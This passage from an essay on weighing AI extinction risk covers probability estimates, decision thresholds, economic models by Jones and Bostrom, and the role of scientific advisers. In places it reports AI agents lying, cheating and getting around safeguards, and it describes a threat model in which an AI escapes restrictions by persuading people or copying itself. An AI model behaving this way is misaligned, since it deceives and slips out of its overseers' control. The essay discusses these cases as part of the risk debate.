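The experiments measured what people thought after reading five headlines, not after years of coverage. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could rate every risk highly, while legislatures and foundations have to choose between them. The experiments are evidence against the idea that talk of extinction makes ordinary readers care less about bias or fraud, but they don't show how it affects funding and legislation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, reaches the same conclusion. Hoes herself, in a statement from the University of Zurich, claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

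In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked for effects on institutions. They examined the complaint that talk of extinction fuels investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, helps companies turn the discussion toward future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. They found little support for it. For example, funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks.

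These examples show that politicians can still act on present harms, but not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. (One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, also works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extinction risk.) Comparing legislatures before and after extinction became a popular topic would not show this either, because ChatGPT arrived at about the same time and changed much else. A better study would compare legislatures that heard a lot about extinction with similar ones that heard little, and count the bills on fraud or discrimination that each passed.

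### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Ball also complains that nobody asked the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger where he got his estimate of at least a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade. To Ball, the number "seems plucked out of thin air". Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), but his agreement doesn't explain where the number came from.

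The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic in only a few ways, and that none of them works for AI existential risk.

Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough to support such an estimate. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and have a physical theory good enough to estimate how often a huge one will occur. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a 2026 workshop paper, still described both the scenarios and the numbers that go into them as contested.

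That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts and skilled general forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The experts' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The general forecasters' median was 0.38%.

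A good track record wouldn't help much, because ordinary questions hardly test skill with very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who is always exactly right and another who is equally good except that they never go below 1%. The second could overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet they calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of scoring better under a common scoring rule. That figure assumes the two answer different questions, which adds a lot of noise. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough by a simple calculation, but that is still far more than anyone will make about catastrophes.

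This is a strong case against treating 3% or 10% as a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on an openly stated value judgment to argue that governments should therefore ignore the estimates. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing powerful models openly, for instance, would place a heavy burden on some people, and the government would owe them a better justification than a guess.

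Many people will find that principle attractive, but it doesn't clearly favor leaving AI companies alone. Someone who thinks the companies are exposing everyone to a serious risk could reply that it is also controversial to believe AI is safe enough, and that the public never agreed to bet on that belief. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* similarly argues that a claim of safety should have stronger evidence behind it the worse and less reversible a failure would be. The two sides then disagree about the burden of proof, as Andreessen and the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence did.

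### A risk that science might not see

Better research may not supply the missing evidence. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine the hypothesis that almost any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether this is true and ask how anyone could find out. We can't safely test the hypothesis directly unless we are already confident that it is false. Even indirect experiments usually require building powerful AI, which would add to the risk if there is one.

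Researchers could instead study the problem with a mathematical model, but a model that leaves out the danger can't show whether the danger is real. Kovarik and colleagues compare this to using a model in which the Moon stands still to predict whether a rocket will miss it. To test the usual argument for extinction, a model has to allow the AI to take almost anything apart for resources and to get around restrictions, for example by persuading people or copying itself. It must also include some outcome that stands for extinction, and it can't reduce the AI's choices to "help" and "harm". Each requirement makes the model more complicated, and a model that meets them all may be too complicated to prove anything about. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the risk might be "invisible" to existing scientific methods, whether or not it is real.

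If Kovarik and colleagues are right, scientific proof of the danger would be missing whether or not the danger was real. Its absence then has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should barely change anyone's estimate. This weakens the skeptic's argument that the danger would have shown up by now, but it doesn't support the pessimist either. Kovarik and colleagues accept that researchers might split the question into smaller parts and study each with a manageable model. Their hypothesis also concerns an AI with unlimited power to pursue its goal, and such an AI may never exist.

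### Cotra's reply and the cost of waiting

In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) thinks the danger is much greater than Narayanan and Kapoor do but is unusually sympathetic to their standards. She compares science to a court, where judges exclude rumors even though some are true. Scientists are similarly slow to accept arguments that may be correct. Svante Arrhenius, for example, estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, probably about eighty years before scientists came close to a consensus. Cotra still wants policymakers to respect the difference between speculation and established science, because she guesses that looser standards would be more likely to lead to bans on vaccines than to thoughtful rules for AI.

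But Cotra also thinks these cautious standards "have a serious chance of getting us killed" in the case of AI, because the technology changes faster than researchers can study it. In 2025 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published a randomized trial in which early-2025 AI tools seemed to make programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to repeat the study with newer tools, some programmers dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on because they didn't want to risk having to work without AI. This made the question much harder to answer by experiment than it had been a year earlier.

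Cotra thinks a consensus strong enough to support serious technical standards might still form in time, because AI is producing new evidence so quickly. Researchers once debated whether anyone would connect AI agents to the internet or let them run unsupervised, and people now do both. Researchers have also seen thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards.

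Narayanan and Kapoor therefore largely agree with Cotra about how weak the evidence is. They disagree partly about the danger itself and partly about the consequences of waiting for better evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may prove unnecessary and waiting may leave society unprepared. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a post on a forum about doing good effectively, objects that drastic action against AI needs extraordinary evidence. A commenter replied that doing nothing is a decision too. The post's author answered that donors can spend their money on causes with better evidence instead. Donors can do that, but a government deciding on a new AI system has to either allow it or not.

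We can add the cost of waiting to the threshold rule. Suppose a year of research would show for certain whether a danger is real, and let h be the chance that by then it would be too late to prevent the harm. Waiting does damage only if the danger is real and the year was too long, so its expected cost is p × h × M. Acting now is a mistake only if there is no danger, at an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. So:

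**Act now when p × h × M > (1 − p) × F.**

Ana and Ben both put the danger at 20%. With Ana's ratio of nine to one, the comparison is between 0.2 × h × 9 and 0.8, so she should act now if h is above about 44% and otherwise wait for the research. Ben's ratio is one to one, so he should wait whatever h is. Waiting is worth less to both of them if the research might prove inconclusive, as Kovarik and colleagues fear.

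Ana could therefore change her mind just by learning how quickly the chance to stop the system is disappearing, even if she learned nothing new about how dangerous it is. Christiano, for example, thinks AI companies would need at least months, and possibly six to twelve, to fix their security. If he is right, a government that waits a year for better evidence before ordering the repairs could be without them for two years.

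## Stating the value premises and varying them

Ana thinks missing a real danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and Ben thinks the two are equally bad. Either ratio could come from several value judgments. Ana might care about people not yet born, or dread the worst case, or object that nobody consulted the public. Ben needs to know which reason she has before he can tell what would change her mind.

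### Five premises that often decide the argument

How bad a small risk of extinction is depends heavily on how much future people count. If releasing an AI model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, Häggström (2025) calculates in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the expected death toll is 8,000 counting only people alive today. It rises to 10 billion if we also count the 10 quadrillion people who could still live on Earth, by Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate. The case for counting them is that happiness and suffering matter just as much if they come later, while the case against is that people who never exist miss nothing. Shulman and Thornley add in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that the argument from future generations "overshoots", because it would also justify governments imposing extreme costs on people today for minuscule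 reductions in risk.

People also differ in their attitude to risk. A 1% chance of losing 8 billion people and the certain loss of 80 million have the same expected number of deaths, and someone who treats them alike can argue that any other rule accepts more deaths on average. But an average offers little reassurance when humanity can go extinct only once. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each of us state our "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction we would accept for the sake of AI. His own is 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because the risks accumulate, and after 35 releases at 2% each the chance of extinction would exceed 50%.

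People also differ in how much they stand to gain or lose. An 85-year-old may lose little in a disaster and gain centuries from a cure for aging, while a healthy 20-year-old can afford to wait for safer AI. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, so anyone who gives extra weight to the worse off has a reason to hurry. Someone who thinks that 70 years make a full life would instead give priority to the young and wait longer. The people who build a successful system may also collect much of the profit and glory, though everyone shares the danger.

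Consent can matter even when the odds are good. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers, whereas AI companies have asked almost none of the people they may be endangering. Giving each of 8 billion people a veto would stop nearly every large project, so Häggström asks for democratic consent instead. Patients who would die waiting for a cure could also object that nobody asked them about a delay.

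Finally, some people would not mind if AI systems eventually replaced humanity, as long as those systems had good lives. They argue that every generation leaves the world to descendants with strange values, and that AI systems would be descendants of a kind. Their opponents reply that such systems might feel nothing, and that even if they were happy, this would not excuse killing the people they replaced. As with Carlsmith's sixth premise, evidence about whether AI systems can be conscious would help but would not settle the disagreement.

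### Is a ten-year delay worth it?

A sensitivity analysis shows which of these premises affect a particular decision. Suppose that delaying superintelligence by ten years would cut the risk of extinction from 5% to 4%. Suppose also that AI would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that now occur each year, which is a very generous empirical premise.

If we count only people now alive, the delay leads to up to 600 million deaths (10 × 60 million) and saves 80 million lives in expectation (1% of 8 billion), so it looks like a terrible mistake. If we keep the same facts but also count 100 billion future people, the delay saves 1.08 billion lives in expectation (1% of 108 billion) and looks well worth it.

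We can also calculate where the answer changes. The delay breaks even if each future person counts about 52% as much as a living one, because 80 million + 0.52 × 1 billion = 600 million. Someone who counts only the living would favor the delay if a death by extinction were at least 7.5 times as bad as an ordinary death. Someone who counts future people fully, but thinks AI successors would be half as good as the people they replaced, should narrowly oppose the delay. Extinction would then destroy only half the value of those 100 billion lives, so the delay would save the equivalent of 580 million lives, just short of the 600 million needed to break even.

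Different facts can change the answer just as easily:

| Facts assumed | Lives the delay costs | Lives saved, counting only the living | Lives saved, counting 100 billion future people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 600 million | 80 million | 1.08 billion |
| AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths | 60 million | 80 million | 1.08 billion |
| The delay cuts the risk only from 5% to 4.9% | 600 million | 8 million | 108 million |
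| The delay cuts the risk from 15% to 5% | 600 million | 800 million | 10.8 billion |

The two value premises lead to different decisions only in the first row. Both support the delay in the second and fourth rows, and both count against it in the third. Two people arguing about the moral importance of future generations might therefore do better to ask how much safer a delay would make AI.

### The values inside a simple count

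Gowers's remark that a 0.1% reduction in the risk would save over eight million expected lives looks like plain arithmetic, but it contains at least four value premises:

- Only people now alive count.
- Every life counts the same, whether the person is 5 or 95.
- A small chance of saving everyone is worth as much as saving eight million people for certain.
- Extinction is no worse than the same number of separate deaths.

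Gowers uses the figure to argue that mathematicians' work on AI safety is "surely" worth doing. The figure is enough to support that conclusion because the effort is small compared with eight million lives, and anyone who counts future people or thinks extinction is especially bad will get a larger total. The main objection might come from people who think we should ignore very small chances of success.

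Counting years of life instead of lives would replace the second premise. Suppose that AI gave the people it saved ten more years on average, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person. The ten-year delay would then mean losing 6 billion years of life and saving 3.2 billion. It would still be a mistake for someone who counted only the living, but the loss would be less than twice the gain, instead of 7.5 times as large.

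### Jones: how much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how large an extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses importance as people get richer, represented by η in the Ramsey formula and γ (gamma) in Jones's models.

In the simpler of Jones's two models, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Using AI for another year then brings an expected loss of 1% × v and a gain of 10%, so people should stop when v reaches 10. In the United States v is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year.

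As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to live for and need money less. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's. If γ is 1, then v = 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when c is e⁴, or about 55. If γ is 2, then v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is about 1.57.

| γ | Consumption when people should stop | Years of using AI | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
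| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

So a person whose γ is 1 should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, while a person whose γ is 2 should accept only a one-in-25 chance. But if AI's yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, people should stop when v reached 5. Since v is already 6, they should not start at all, whichever of the three values of γ they hold. Jones says that both yearly risks are made up. The yearly risk is an empirical premise that nobody can yet measure, and it matters at least as much here as the value premise.

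Economists can estimate γ from people's own choices, but relying on that estimate takes a value judgment, as it did with market returns.

In the second model, the risk comes all at once, and AI may also help people live longer. If γ is 2 and AI only speeds up growth, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7.1%, because when γ is above 1 there is a limit to how much consumption can improve a life. But if AI also halves the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk rises to 29%. The value of longer life has no such limit in the model, and longer life is the same kind of good that extinction would take away.

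In Jones's model, people who care more about the future accept less risk only if AI does not lengthen lives. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30% to 91% if the death rate halves, because all future generations would live longer too and more people would be alive at any time. This increase assumes that people would never live longer without this AI. If a safer system could bring the same benefit 50 years later, hardly any of the future benefit would depend on taking the risk now. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk can fall no further.

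### Bostrom: counting only people now alive

Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade many people that the loss of future generations would be the worst thing about extinction. In his 2026 paper, he deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive today will die without some enormous advance in medicine.

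The simplest version compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if AI kept their risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

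Few people want superintelligence either now or never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make it safer. These are some of the best waiting times when people discount the future by 3% a year, are somewhat averse to risk, and expect life after a successful launch to be twice as good:

| Yearly cut in the risk from safety work | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
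|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | 4 days | 4.4 years | 32 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | 4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |

The value premises are the same throughout the table, yet the advice ranges from launching now to never launching. Bostrom thinks safety work would go fastest once researchers had the finished system to study, so he suggests moving quickly toward the capability and then perhaps pausing briefly before using it widely. He also writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply" any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could push the work into secret or military programs, or become permanent.

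Bostrom's basic model makes waiting look worse than it is because of an empirical assumption that 2.5% of people die each year, which is what 40 remaining years of life would imply if the death rate never changed with age. Without discounting, as in this model, waiting another year makes sense roughly as long as the risk falls by more than the chance of dying before the launch. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting removes 2 percentage points. Waiting then brings little benefit, and the best delay is about eight months.

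But the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites amount to only about 0.75% of the world's population a year. At that rate, his formula gives a delay of about 11 years. The true delay would be somewhat shorter, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, and the death rate matters less in the versions with discounting. Still, a reader who shared all of Bostrom's values could reasonably want to wait much longer than he suggests.

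Other critics object to the values. In the comments on an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Oliver Habryka argues that the choice of ethical framework settles the answer in advance, and that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. This criticism is fair for the 97% figure but less so for the waiting times, which depend heavily on the facts. Bostrom answers that he does not hold this ethical view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible one.

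Jan Kulveit objects in the same discussion that besides long and pleasant lives, living people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replies that people who want more time for their children also want to save their parents, so the two wishes may cancel out. He leaves the wish for humanity to survive to a separate analysis. This is a large omission, because people with that wish would lose more in an extinction than their own remaining years. The strength of the wish can be studied. One commenter cites survey research in which people asked in the plainest way did not find extinction uniquely bad, and Habryka points to governments that plan for nuclear waste centuries ahead.

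In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He offers no survey, but one would be easy to run. He also complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", and argues that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. The comparison with surgery is weakest on this point, because a surgical patient chooses the operation and risks only one life.

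### Conclusions that hold under many values

A conclusion is robust across values if it follows from each value premise that people in the dispute hold. Such a conclusion is often the most useful result of a sensitivity analysis, because people can act on it together without first settling a long-standing philosophical question.

Shulman and Thornley argue that the case for spending more to prevent catastrophes is robust in this way. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. If such an event killed five billion of nine billion people, the average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.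 They conclude that the US government should do much more even if future generations do not matter at all. Someone who cares about those generations will agree, and may also want to pay for refuges from which civilization could recover.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion about AI alone. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. How much to spend depends on three factors:

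**spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life**

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones takes a cautious 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk, and 180 years' worth of consumption for the value of an average American's remaining life. Multiplying these gives 0.018, or spending of about 1.8% of national income. In most of the cases Jones tried, spending at least 1% a year was justified without giving any weight to future generations.

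This conclusion holds across different values, but it still depends on the facts. If the risk is very low and money does little to reduce it, the best level of spending in Jones's model is zero. If spending did nothing to reduce the risk, caring more about the future would not justify it. The conclusion also supports only paying for safety research and better defenses, not a ten-year delay, which would cost far more and need its own argument.

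### Rights and consent

AlgorithmWatch's objection about rights applies to all of these sums, because they let one person's gain make up for another's loss. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the chance of extinction in his model could also stand for the share of humanity that AI is expected to kill. A 5% chance of killing everyone then counts the same as killing 400 million people, chosen by lottery, to give everyone else centuries of life. Hardly anyone would allow the lottery, and some people will conclude that launching a dangerous AI system is wrong for the same reason. Others will reply that exposing people to a risk is different from deliberately killing them, and that every country accepts this difference when it allows driving.

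Anyone who appeals to rights has to say how much risk violates them. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of setting off a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe, and nobody needs the world's permission to do that. A right never to face risk from other people would forbid almost everything. A more practical rule might forbid exposing humanity to more than a 1% chance of extinction unless most people agree. Such a rule excludes some options before anyone adds up the lives at stake.

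If most people have not agreed, that rule excludes both options in the example of the ten-year delay. Launching now carries a 5% risk of extinction, and launching in ten years carries 4%. Someone who accepts the rule would reject both and ask for another option, such as a longer delay or a vote.

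## Who should answer which part

A rule might forbid exposing humanity to more than a 1% chance of extinction unless most people agree. Someone has to estimate the chance, someone has to choose 1% rather than 0.1% or 5%, and someone has to find out what most people think. Weber would have left the estimate to scientists and the choice of limit to everyone else. In the 1970s the psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman tried that division of labor on a dispute about police ammunition.

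### The Denver police bullet

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed handgun bullets, which they thought did too little to stop a wounded person from firing back. The chief recommended a hollow-point bullet that flattens on impact, saying it would stop people more reliably and be less likely to ricochet. Opponents, who included the American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups, said these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets, which cause worse injuries.

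Public hearings followed, and both sides appealed to ballistics experts for support, according to *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018). People argued for or against particular bullets, which made it hard to tell whether they disagreed about what a bullet did or about what a police bullet ought to do. Hammond and Adelman thought that the policymakers were judging ballistics without being qualified to, while the ballistics experts were making policy decisions and doing it poorly.

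They began by finding out what the policymakers wanted from a bullet. Three things mattered: how well it stopped people, how likely it was to injure them seriously, and how much it endangered bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each of the three. Finally, Hammond and Adelman combined the ratings with weights for the three aims:

**score = w₁ × stopping power + w₂ × low risk of injury + w₃ × safety of bystanders**

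The weights add up to 1 and express a value judgment, while the ratings are empirical premises. Here is how the formula works with invented ratings from 0 to 100, where higher is better:

| | Stopping power | Low risk of injury | Safety of bystanders | Score with equal weights | Score if stopping power gets 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old bullet | 40 | 50 | 50 | 47 | 42 |
| Bullet A | 90 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 78 |
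| Bullet B | 65 | 60 | 60 | 62 | 64 |

Bullet B wins with equal weights, but bullet A wins if stopping power gets more than about 55% of the weight. The old bullet loses to bullet B under any weights because it is worse in all three respects.

Similarly, in Denver, Hammond and Adelman used equal weights to find a bullet that had more stopping power than the old one, was less likely to cause serious injury and was less of a threat to bystanders. The police and the city council accepted it, and the police began using it.

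The study is a famous success for separating facts from values, but much of that success was due to the facts of the case. Stopping power depends largely on the width of the entry wound, and the danger to bystanders on how deeply the bullet penetrates, so a city could improve both at once. Anyone who cared about any of the three aims had a reason to prefer the new bullet to the old one. The weights given to those aims mattered only for choosing among the possible replacements.

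Equal weights were also less neutral than they sound. The experts' ratings for injury and for danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so in practice two-thirds of the total weight went to a single quality. The formula also covered only the listed aims, so a resident whose main worry was how often the police fired their guns would have found no place for it.

### Separating the assessment from the decision

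In 1983 the US National Research Council, which advises the federal government, recommended a similar division for toxic chemicals and other hazards. Risk assessors would establish whether a substance does harm, how the harm varies with the dose, how much of it people are exposed to, and how large the resulting risk is. Risk managers would decide what to do about it, taking costs, politics and public values into account. The council wanted agencies to keep assessment and management distinct but not to put them in separate organizations, because assessors need to know what the managers have to decide. It also acknowledged that assessors often have to fill gaps in the evidence with assumptions that are partly matters of policy. One such choice is whether to assume that dioxin has a safe dose.

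An assessment can be accurate and still answer the wrong question. If scientists estimate the danger from a polluted river for an adult who eats its fish once a month, the estimate is of little use to a family that eats the fish 20 times a month and takes in 20 times as much of the pollutant. In a 1996 report, *Understanding Risk*, the council therefore asked agencies to involve the people affected from the start, including in the choice of which harms to study. Agencies were to alternate between analysis and public discussion, using each to inform the other. This is less neat than the 1983 scheme, but it gives the family an answer it can use.

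The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz wanted a much sharper separation. From 1967 he argued for a "science court", in which scientists on opposite sides of a technical dispute would present evidence and cross-examine each other before a panel of scientific judges. The judges would rule only on the facts and leave policy to elected officials. A federal task force recommended trying the idea in 1976, but no permanent court followed.

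Even a court restricted to facts would face value judgments. Mazur (1981), in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values*, points out that it is hard to show that an effect does not exist, and imagines someone telling a science court that drinking five gallons of apple juice a year is harmful. Suppose researchers follow 3,000 drinkers and none comes to harm. If the juice harmed one drinker in 1,000, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no harm in a group that size (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In a country with 300 million drinkers, that risk would mean harm to 300,000 people.

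The judges could accurately rule that "the study found no harm and makes a rate above one in 1,000 unlikely", but ruling that "apple juice is safe" would mean deciding how much risk people should accept. Calling an AI model safe because it behaved well in 3,000 tests would also mean deciding this, since people may use the model millions of times a day and even rare failures could happen often.

Roger Pielke Jr., one of Douglas's critics, described four roles for scientists in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. A pure scientist publishes research and takes no interest in its use. A science arbiter answers decision makers' factual questions. An issue advocate argues for a particular policy. An honest broker sets out a range of policies and their likely consequences, so that the decision maker can choose among them. Pielke thought all four legitimate but objected to "stealth" advocates, who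 push a policy while claiming only to report the science.

An arbiter advising a government worried about an AI model might say how often the model's safeguards fail. An honest broker would also explain what would probably happen if the government allowed the model's release, delayed it, or restricted the model to vetted users. The broker can still influence the decision by leaving options out. A minister who hears only about a full release and a permanent ban may choose the release without learning that a three-month delay was possible.

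Roussos (2023), in *Roles for scientists in policymaking*, argues that philosophers have neglected this kind of influence because they concentrate on how scientists reach their probabilities. Scientists also raise the alarm, frame the problem, propose policies, judge which ones would work, and supply the analogies that help ministers understand them. In a decision table like the one for the pause, where the rows list the options and the columns list the possible states of the world, an adviser can report every probability impartially and still have chosen most of the options.

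### Advice that is both neutral and useful

Roussos uses the term "neutral advisor ideal" for the view that scientists should give policymakers value-free information and leave the decisions to them. The saying that experts should be "on tap, but not on top" is attributed, perhaps wrongly, to Winston Churchill.

*COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* (2021) presents a problem with this ideal: we expect advisers to be useful as well as neutral about moral and political values. An adviser who reports only the chemical changes in a lake after acid rain hasn't told a minister whether those changes are bad. One who says the rain has "damaged" the lake is more helpful, but has also classed the changes as harm before anyone could debate whether they are. A minister who doesn't want to act then has to dispute the science or argue that a remedy would cost too much.

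Advisers who try to stay out of politics can keep policymakers from considering an option, as British scientists did when they were slow to study a lockdown.

An American case from 1976 went wrong in the other direction. That February, swine flu broke out among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one soldier. The advisory committee of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) at first recommended producing a vaccine but not giving it to people. The CDC's director wanted mass vaccination, and telephoned the members to ask whether they would oppose a recommendation to immunize all Americans within three months. All of them agreed or at least went along, and President Gerald Ford accepted the plan.

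By the end of the year 40 million people had been vaccinated, at a cost of $135 million. No pandemic came, and researchers linked the vaccine to an increased risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease of the nervous system.

The plan may have been a reasonable gamble, since even a small chance of a pandemic like the one of 1918 might justify an expensive precaution. But the poll did not show whether a member who did not object thought a pandemic was likely, or thought it was unlikely but still worth the expense of preventing. If the members had given a probability and the president had decided how much to spend on a danger of that size, Americans would at least have known to hold the members responsible for a mistake in the estimate and the president responsible for a mistake in the spending.

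*COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* concludes that no committee can escape the dilemma by itself, because moving toward one expectation means moving away from the other. It recommends setting up committees so that the public can scrutinize their judgments. In *Public Reason, Values in Science, and the Shifting Boundaries*, Badano mentions that democratic theorists have proposed making disagreements visible by publishing the votes and by letting dissenting members write minority opinions, as judges do.

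### Which values may an adviser use?

If advisers can't avoid value judgments, they need to know which ones they are entitled to make. Badano draws on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of public reason, which holds that people in a free society will always disagree about religion and morality, so political decisions should rest on reasons that people with very different outlooks could accept. Rawls applied this duty to judges, legislators and government leaders, and Badano extends it to scientists who advise policymakers. These advisers should base their value judgments on a conception of justice that treats everyone as free and equal and doesn't depend on any one religion or philosophy of life. Other researchers may use other values, but they should disclose them clearly enough for advisers to recognize them and filter them out.

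An adviser on AI who followed this rule could demand strong evidence of safety because a failure might kill people or take away their basic liberties. But they could not relax that standard out of a belief that replacing humanity with machines is the next step in cosmic evolution, or tighten it out of a belief that machines offend God.

The rule excludes some values but allows many others. Ana and Ben could each defend their view of how bad a missed danger is, compared with a false alarm, without appealing to religion or a philosophy of life. Badano accepts that public reason will not end such disagreements and that a committee may sometimes have to vote. So the rule doesn't remove the need to report the result under more than one value.

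Other philosophers, such as Philip Kitcher, would have scientists use the values that citizens hold, or would hold after an informed discussion. Hilligardt, in *Science as Public Service*, thinks this is too demanding a standard for democracy. Civil servants constantly interpret vague instructions and balance conflicting goals without a vote on each judgment. Early Western democracies let politicians appoint public officials much as they liked, to make government more democratic. But jobs went to relatives and protégés, and every change of government disrupted the work. Many countries later gave their officials more independence.

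Hilligardt argues that scientists, like civil servants, may sometimes go against the public's expressed views, provided that their judgments fit the role society has given them and the basic principles of public institutions, and that other institutions limit their power. On this view, the institution as a whole needs democratic approval, not every value judgment made inside it. This makes sense for a government laboratory deciding how to classify an ambiguous test result. It is less persuasive for deciding how much risk of extinction to accept, because that decision is too large to treat as a detail of somebody's job.

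Hilligardt also limits the argument to publicly funded science and research for regulators, and explicitly excludes commercial research. Companies do much of the safety testing of advanced AI themselves. Their researchers may be as conscientious as civil servants, but no public body appointed them to judge what the public interest requires.

Experts also rarely have expertise in every part of a decision. Mills's *The Role of Judgment and Deliberation in Science-Based Policy* gives the example of building a nuclear power plant, which may call for engineers, architects, environmental scientists, lawyers, economists, elected officials and local residents as well as nuclear physicists. The physicists are laypeople on most of the relevant questions, just as the mathematicians who wrote to the Royal Society were on biological weapons. Local residents may also contribute facts that no specialist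 has, such as which road floods every spring and would be useless in an evacuation. Leaving every factual question to scientists and every value question to the public would exclude that knowledge.

### What the International AI Safety Report leaves to others

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing AI has to an official scientific assessment. More than 100 experts write it under the leadership of Yoshua Bengio. The 2026 edition summarizes the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them, but makes no specific policy recommendations. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change similarly describes its work as "policy-relevant, and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive".

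This restraint leaves the choice of policy to governments, but choosing topics still takes a value judgment. The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI's capabilities, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The 2025 edition also had sections on bias, copyright and environmental damage. A narrower report can go into more depth, and even under the value-free ideal, researchers may choose their subjects by what they care about. But a minister who reads only the 2026 edition shouldn't conclude that a harm it treats briefly is a small one. Someone whose main concern is an algorithm that wrongly refuses people loans is in the same position as the family by the river.

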